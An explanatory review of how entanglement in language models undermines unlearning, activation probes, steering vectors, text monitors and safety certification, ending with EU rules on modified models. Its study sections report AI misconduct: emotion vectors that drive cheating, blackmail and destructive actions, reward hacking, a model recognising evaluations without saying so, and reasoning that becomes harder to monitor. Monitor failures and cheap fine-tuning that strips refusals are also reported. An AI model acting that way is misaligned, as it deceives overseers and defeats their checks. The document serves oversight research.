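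Leaving hacking data out of training probably removes only part of a model's hacking ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, so a model that programs well may still have many of the skills an attacker needs, even if it was trained on few examples of attacks.

The timing may also have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. If the company left the material out only at this later stage, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks. *Deep Ignorance* and SGTM worked on models from the start of training, so Kimi isn't a fair test of either approach.

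It is hard to tell what else leaving out the hacking data harmed. On the company's own benchmark for long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with about 56% for K3, so its programming ability didn't collapse. But the additional training could have masked a loss. A better test would compare K3.1 Pro with a version trained in the same way but with the hacking data included, on both programming tasks and refusals.

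### When removal can be selective

Removal has worked best for topics with a recognizable body of text and facts that the model's other abilities seldom depend on. Biology in an encyclopedia is a fairly good example, and Spanish in a bilingual model is a better one. Hacking is a poor example because it consists largely of skills that a good programmer has anyway. Removal also works better early, before the model has learned the material and built other abilities on it. If refusals in several domains depend on the same mechanism, as the results from Mistral and Qwen suggest, then refusals in one domain are harder to isolate than a body of facts.

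If a developer keeps some of the retain set out of training, those examples can show that the model still handles the kinds of text in the set. But the average loss can hide serious damage to a rare behavior. Suppose refusals make up 1% of the retain set, and unlearning reduces the model's probability of giving each one from 90% to 10%. The loss on those examples rises by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but the average rises by only 0.022. A developer who looked only at the average would probably dismiss this as noise, so it is better to measure refusals separately. The number of prompts also matters, because a model that passes all of 100 held-out tests of some behavior could still fail about 3% of the time.

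Choosing what to include in the retain set is the larger difficulty. Mushtaq and colleagues could build one from the affected domains because they had already measured refusals in all seven. A developer who removes virology has no such list of what might depend on it, and labels are a poor guide to side effects. Plainly worded harmful requests wouldn't be enough either, as Goyal and Daumé's results with adversarial text showed. The most informative tests would therefore cover behaviors that weren't part of the training, such as honesty, refusal under attack and cheating on long tasks.

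## What entanglement means for oversight by separate parts

Developers can't always remove what makes a model dangerous, so they also rely on safeguards. Often, one part of the system is responsible for safety, and the developer checks that part by itself, then trusts it while changing the rest. This works only if the other changes don't affect that part. The table shows how the four senses of entanglement can affect four such parts.

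| Part responsible for safety | Overlapping directions | Steering the model | Training the model further | Links in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal mechanism | Can weaken it | Can weaken it | Can weaken it | Can mislead it |
| A steering vector kept on in deployment | Can cause side effects | Can change its effect | Can change its effect | Can cause side effects |
| A probe that reads the activations | Can distort its score | Can distort its score | Can distort its score | Can cause false alarms |
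| A separate model that reads the text | No effect | No effect | No direct effect | Can cause errors |

### Safeguards that take part in the computation

The refusal mechanism is the part most exposed to entanglement, because it shares activations and weights with everything else the model does. Even if it were isolated, it would depend on earlier layers to identify what a request is about.

Unlike refusal training, a steering vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off and compare the model's behavior with and without it. But it can have side effects while it is on, as when a vector for JSON output weakened refusals. Further training can also change how the model uses the vector's direction, even if the vector stays the same. And a vector with a safe-sounding label can make a model less safe. For example, the "peaceful" vector made Mythos Preview more destructive.

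A probe avoids side effects of this kind because it only reads. It computes a score from the activation h and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T:

score = w·h + b

However, anything that moves h along w also changes the score. If a developer steers the model with αv, the score at that layer changes by α(w·v), regardless of what v is meant to do. A vector meant to shorten answers could therefore trigger a harmfulness alarm or suppress one.

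### Whether probes survive an update

Further training is the more common threat to a probe, because companies update their models regularly. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of model update. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random prompt it should flag higher than a random prompt it shouldn't.

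Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when it started from a quantized model. About one in seven probes had an AUC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, while none of the 840 tested after quantization did.

The information was usually still present, but in a slightly different direction. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss. Duan also used unlabeled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 damaged cases, though by a lenient standard that required recovering only half the lost AUC.

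The damage depended partly on the subject of the fine-tuning. Harmfulness probes got worse mainly after fine-tuning on safety and hardly changed after fine-tuning on privacy. Privacy probes, however, lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC after all three kinds of fine-tuning in the repair test, including fine-tuning unrelated to privacy.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

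After a rotation of 35 degrees, if nothing else changes, the old probe still picks up cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two groups, which is enough when the groups are far apart. In the DeepSeek versions, the safety direction also rotated about as much as 38 directions unrelated to safety, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. Probes for truth may be even more stable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) retrained such probes after fine-tuning a model on each of 30 personas, and the new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, an angle of 14 degrees.

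The choice of test may explain much of the gap between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan's probe trained on XSTest was the most stable of the four, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 36% for the other harmfulness probe. Duan also counted probes at six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos chose layers where the two groups were easy to separate.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

A probe can stop working as deployed even if its AUC is stable. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while the alarm depends on whether a score reaches T. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts set off the alarm.

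Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons between public versions of models. They set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, then kept it fixed. After the update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause that rise.

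Shire and Kim also found that realignment like Duan's can restore the ranking without restoring the false-alarm rate. With one mapping method, the rate stayed off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested. Running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing T again was simpler and worked better. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now catches still requires labeled examples of them.

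A company that switches to a different model altogether can't reuse an ordinary probe, because the activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text through its angles to a few hundred reference texts:

angle = arccos[ (u·v) / (‖u‖·‖v‖) ]

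Here u and v are the model's activations for the monitored text and a reference text, joined across all layers. Both models process the same reference texts, so the lists of angles are comparable. On average, a probe moved to another model kept at least 85% of its above-chance AUC, but probes that predicted the correct answer kept about 99% on two-option MMLU questions and only 58% on the TruthfulQA version. Because the results vary this much, a developer who moves a set of probes to a new model has to retest each one.

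Even without a model update, probes can respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful rather than whether it is. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They weren't simply detecting keywords, since they beat a words-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on the second set.

### A separate model that reads the text

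A separate checker has its own weights and activations, so steering or training the main model can't disturb it or move its threshold. Duan notes that this makes such checkers easier to reuse across models. A developer could lose some of this independence by building the checker from the same base model and training it on the main model's outputs, because the checker could pick up the main model's traits from that data, as sometimes happens in subliminal learning.

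Links in meaning between concepts still matter, because the checker is usually a language model with its own associations. Changes to the main model also change what the checker reads. If steering with "Portugal" makes the main model answer in Portuguese, a checker trained mostly on English may miss more harmful answers, even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

A checker's main weakness is that it has access only to text. The cheating that Sofroniew and colleagues produced with the "desperate" vector sometimes came with composed, unemotional text that gave no sign of what was driving the model toward the shortcut. A checker might still catch the cheating by examining the code, but it would have to detect that a program that passes every test fails on other inputs. Weakening the "calm" vector led to about as much cheating but with obvious outbursts, so tone is a poor guide to the risk.

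Text may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a reason to use probes and text checkers together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system, in which a separate model is the next layer after the activation probes.

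### Desperation as a general warning

Entanglement can also help oversight. If desperation promotes both blackmail and cheating, a monitor for desperation might warn of either, and perhaps of misconduct nobody has anticipated. Sofroniew and colleagues propose measuring emotion vectors during training and deployment for this reason. A spike in desperation or panic would trigger closer scrutiny of the model's output.

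The same generality causes false alarms. The "desperate" vector also activates when the model reads someone else's desperate email, or detects that it is running low on tokens during a long coding session. In an invented example, one session in 1,000 involves misconduct, and the monitor catches 80% of those sessions but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 5,000. That many false alarms could be acceptable if each one only sends the session to a second model for review, but not if each one stops the work.

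A desperation monitor would also miss misconduct with other causes. It would probably not flag the destructive actions that "peaceful" and "relaxed" promoted in Mythos Preview. When Qwen3.6-27B cheated without steering, the related task-badness signal rose only slightly beforehand, so the warning may be weak even where the signal is linked to cheating.

The obvious alternative is to probe for the misconduct itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. According to Tsatsos, probes that Bergen and colleagues trained on synthetic examples of reward hacking also worked in test environments they hadn't been trained on. Such a probe should raise fewer irrelevant alarms, but it covers only one kind of misconduct. The best test of a desperation monitor would be whether it catches other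 kinds that the specialized probes miss.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they can build a probe or an emotion vector. Entanglement makes this difficult because side effects often appear where the labels suggest no connection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require this choice.

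A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of an ordinary token and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error:

error = ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

This formula doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some runs produced gibberish. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this figure only slightly, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than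 a hidden code.

The method was useful in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which an auditor would be unlikely to have built a probe for in advance. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

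Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the NLA description of any of them referred to an evaluation. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

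These rates are useful mainly for comparison. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it, as expected if the measure tracks recognition of a test. But in the blackmail scenario, the measure found fewer cases than appeared in the model's text, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

In a separate exercise, an AI auditor investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. NLAs trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

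NLAs often invent details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. This makes NLAs better suited to investigating suspicious cases than to constant monitoring.

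Descriptions of activations may also omit small changes that matter for safety. In the invented example of a refusal threshold, a harmful request produces an activation of length 100 with a component of 12 along the refusal direction. That component makes up 1.4% of the squared length, so a description could leave it out and the activation could still be reconstructed almost as accurately. A developer who wants to know whether an update has weakened refusals should still test refusals directly.

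## Whether safety can be certified apart from the rest of the model

Repeating every safety test after every update takes a lot of work. A developer could avoid most of it with a certificate that covered only the model's safety mechanism and stayed valid while engineers improved the model's programming skills or taught it a new language.

### What a separate certificate would claim

Suppose a developer splits a model into a safety part s and the rest, r. Let F(s, r) be the model's harmful compliance rate. With an ordinary test result, the developer claims that F(s, r) is at most some limit ε. With a separate certificate, the developer claims that

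F(s, r′) ≤ ε for every r′ in R

where R contains every version of the rest that the certificate permits. This is a much stronger claim, because it covers versions that nobody has built yet.

Computer security has a similar condition called non-interference, which requires that nothing in one part of a system affects what another part does. An operating system can come close to enforcing it by stopping one program from writing to another's memory. A standard language model has no such barrier, since all its layers read from and write to the same activations.

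To certify safety, the developer needs a guaranteed cap on interference, but the cap can be above zero. For example, if a model carries out 0.1% of harmful requests and no permitted change can add more than 0.1 percentage points, a limit of 0.3% still holds.

This guarantee can fail through causal entanglement or entanglement by training, and a single permitted change that pushes F above ε refutes the certificate. If R includes steering with SAE features, there are many candidates for such a change. Korznikov and colleagues found that 817 of their 1,000 features broke at least one refusal in Llama. Fine-tuning on harmless data is another candidate if R includes it. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training raised harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%.

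A certificate for refusal could also remain true while the model became less safe in some other way. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cut a model's rate of recommending urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not reveal this drop.

### How many tests a certificate would need

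If a model fails a random test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This limit applies only to the tested model and to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

In Llama's case, an upper limit on the original model's failure rate would have implied little about a modified version. Llama had no failures on the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, which would support a limit of 3% if the prompts were a random sample. But steering with SAE features raised the average failure rate to 4.6%.

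The developer could instead test every permitted change, but the number of tests grows quickly. The table assumes 1,000 concepts and 100 prompts, with one steering strength at one layer. A limit of 0.3% requires 1,000 answers for each combination.

| What the developer tests | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Each concept on each prompt, once | 100,000 |
| Each concept on each prompt, with a limit of 0.3% | 100 million |
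| Each pair of concepts on each prompt, with a limit of 0.3% | 50 billion |

Korznikov and colleagues' main test was the size shown in the first row. Testing each concept on only a few prompts would take less work, but a vector's effect on one prompt doesn't reliably predict its effect on others.

Random sampling requires far fewer tests, but it bounds only the average failure rate. Suppose one concept in 1,000 breaks every refusal and the others break none. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, well below the limit, and a test of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations would miss the dangerous concept 37% of the time. The certificate would still be false, because it covers every permitted concept.

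Averaging over prompts can also hide failures, as it does with the retain sets used in unlearning. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned model can get worse on a substantial share of safety prompts even when the average increase in its loss on safe answers stays within a limit.

With fine-tuning, a developer can't list the permitted changes, because each dataset and training run produces a different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A good result for one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when a company uses almost the same procedure.

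### What mathematical proofs can cover

A proof could cover infinitely many changes at once, which no number of tests can do. One approach uses the margin by which a model refuses. Suppose the model refuses when a score g(h) is above a threshold T, and moving the activation h by a distance d changes the score by at most K·d. The model must then still refuse after any change to h shorter than

[g(h) − T] / K

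In the invented example of a refusal threshold, activations have a length of 100, the harmful request scores 12 and the threshold is 8. The score is the component along the refusal direction, so K is 1. If we ignore rescaling, the proof covers any added vector shorter than 12 − 8 = 4, which is a steering strength of 4/100 = 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.75 in their main test.

The guarantee gets much weaker when the change passes through more layers. If each of 16 later layers could magnify a difference by a factor of up to 1.5, K could be as large as 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, and the proof would cover only vectors shorter than 0.006. Real changes would probably have far smaller effects, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

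The same reasoning applies to weights. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a weight matrix, then for an input x the matrix's output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch any vector of length 1. A developer could cap ‖ΔW‖ during fine-tuning, but the proof would still have to account for the change's effect on all the later layers.

A better understanding of the model could tighten these limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation E of how a model works into a program V. The program takes the model's weights θ and computes a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy on a given distribution of inputs:

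V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of the model with weights θ

Without an explanation, the program might have to run the model on every input. That is feasible for the roughly 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A good explanation lets the program check many inputs at once, for example by showing that some of the numbers in a list can't affect the answer.

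The models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) were tiny, with a single attention layer and no feed-forward part, and their task was to find the largest of K numbers. More faithful explanations of a model gave tighter limits on its performance, and there was preliminary evidence that understanding a model also makes the proofs shorter. The main obstacle was that each step of an explanation leaves small errors with no apparent structure, and the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

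Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers has a feed-forward part and rescaling steps, which the study left for future work. The researchers suggest that guarantees may be easier to obtain for typical cases than for the worst case. Typical-case guarantees would be useful, but they wouldn't rule out the rare, dangerous combinations that a safety certificate is meant to cover.

A compact proof also applies to only one set of weights, so the developer has to run the program again after fine-tuning. If the old explanation no longer fits, a worst-case program should return a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Compact proofs might therefore make it easier to certify each new version.

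Even a perfect proof method would need an exact statement to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer like the one for the largest of several numbers. A developer could instead prove something about the refusal signal, or about how another model classifies the answer, and then argue separately that this corresponds to harm.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as test results, proofs and facts about who has access to the system. The developer can state non-interference as an assumption so that a reviewer can question it.

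The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires something close to a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the advanced models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. In the report, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

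The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use, if these materially change the model's abilities or tendencies. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

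The Code thus doesn't treat safety as separate from the rest of the model. But it lets a company reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", and a company could choose those parts by assuming that safety is separate. For instance, it might reuse its old refusal test results after training a model to write better JSON. But steering Llama-2-7B toward JSON weakened its refusals, so the company would need new evidence that its training had no similar effect.

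The duty to reassess also depends on what the company notices. The Code requires lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and monitoring after release. Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so even a formatting update is arguably enough reason to reassess the model. But a company that sees the update as unrelated to safety might see no reason to go beyond the lighter tests and monitoring.

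Under a further rule, companies can skip independent outside testing for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. To qualify, a model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases in ability that don't raise the risk. There must also be no known difference that the company could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

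The benchmark condition seems aimed mainly at dangerous abilities, where a lower score means a safer model. A model that had lost some of its refusals could still pass if its abilities were unchanged. The last condition would exclude that model only if the company knew about the loss or could have foreseen it, and the labels of unrelated concepts are little help in predicting such losses.

### European rules on modified models

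The Code accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act when someone modifies a model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The table summarizes the guidelines.

| Who changes the model | How the guidelines treat it | Main duties |
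|---|---|---|
| The original provider | Still the same model, from the start of pretraining onward | Keep documentation current; for models with systemic risk, keep assessing the risk |
| Another company, with a minor modification | The company doesn't become the model's provider | No duties as a model provider |
| Another company, with a significant modification | The company becomes the provider of the modified model | Document the modification; if the original has systemic risk, take on the full duties for such models |

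A modification is significant if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this threshold as high and says that only exceptional cases will reach it.

Computation is a poor measure of what fine-tuning does to safety. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, another company would become the provider only after training on about 5 trillion more. The 6,000 insecure programming answers that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would total about 3 million tokens at 500 tokens each, less than a millionth of that threshold.

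*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same objection about deliberate attacks. It cites a study in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. In principle, a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could still count as significant, because the computation threshold is only an indication, but a company that checked only the threshold would miss it.

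*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring how a modification changes a model's abilities or its individual answers, with computation and data as possible substitutes. The study was written for the Commission's research service but doesn't represent the Commission's official position. Measuring behavior would detect many more side effects than counting computation if the tests covered safety behavior as well as ability.

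Legal scholars have also proposed sorting modifications by type. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg (2025) would treat jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial, but system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. This would cover deliberate attacks regardless of the resources they require, but would still exclude minor fine-tuning on harmless data.

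Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining one of these systems counts as a substantial modification only if the provider hadn't planned for it in the original assessment. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. In the urgent medical care example, whether a new assessment is needed would remain a legal question even after a drop of 18 percentage points. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that a system can become high-risk just because someone starts using it for a different purpose.

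Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

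### Certifying the whole system

People who think certification can survive entanglement can certify the whole system rather than safety alone. The certificate would cover the exact weights, instructions, tools and filters, and permit only a short list of changes, with a retest after each one. This requires no assumption about how the model stores concepts, because each retest reflects any side effects the change has had on the behaviors tested.

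Limiting the permitted changes makes the testing manageable. If a company allows only ten configurations of a model, it can be 95% confident that all ten have failure rates below 0.3% after running about 1,770 tests on each without a failure, or about 18,000 in total. A company that let customers combine any two of 1,000 steering vectors could never test every combination.

Fine-tuning can be one of the permitted changes if the company certifies the procedure as well as its result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes "recipe cards", which state in advance how often a fine-tuning recipe produces a model that fails its checks. The 3/n rule also works here if each training run counts as one test, so 60 runs without a failure would support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. An auditor can often show that a card is wrong with only a few runs. If a recipe failed at most 5% of the time,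 the chance of seeing three or more failures in five runs would be about 0.1%.

The paper compares these cards with existing rules for planned changes. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that manufacturers record any modification that fails its acceptance criteria and not put it into use. A recipe card would add an estimate of how often modifications will fail. The card would cover only the recipe the company tested, so a new dataset would need new runs.

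Retesting can also certify a model that passed by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a set. If a company trains 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and can be released. The certificate should therefore include the number of failed attempts, and the final test should use new prompts. A separate checker that stays fixed between updates can reduce retesting, although its error rate may change when the main model's output changes.

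The approach works best when one company controls the model. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't limit what other people change or make them retest. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the resulting risk that organizations may use fine-tuned models from public collections without repeating the original safety training. A certificate for the original weights doesn't apply to those models, and under the Commission's guidelines, most people who modified them have no duty as model providers to produce a new one.
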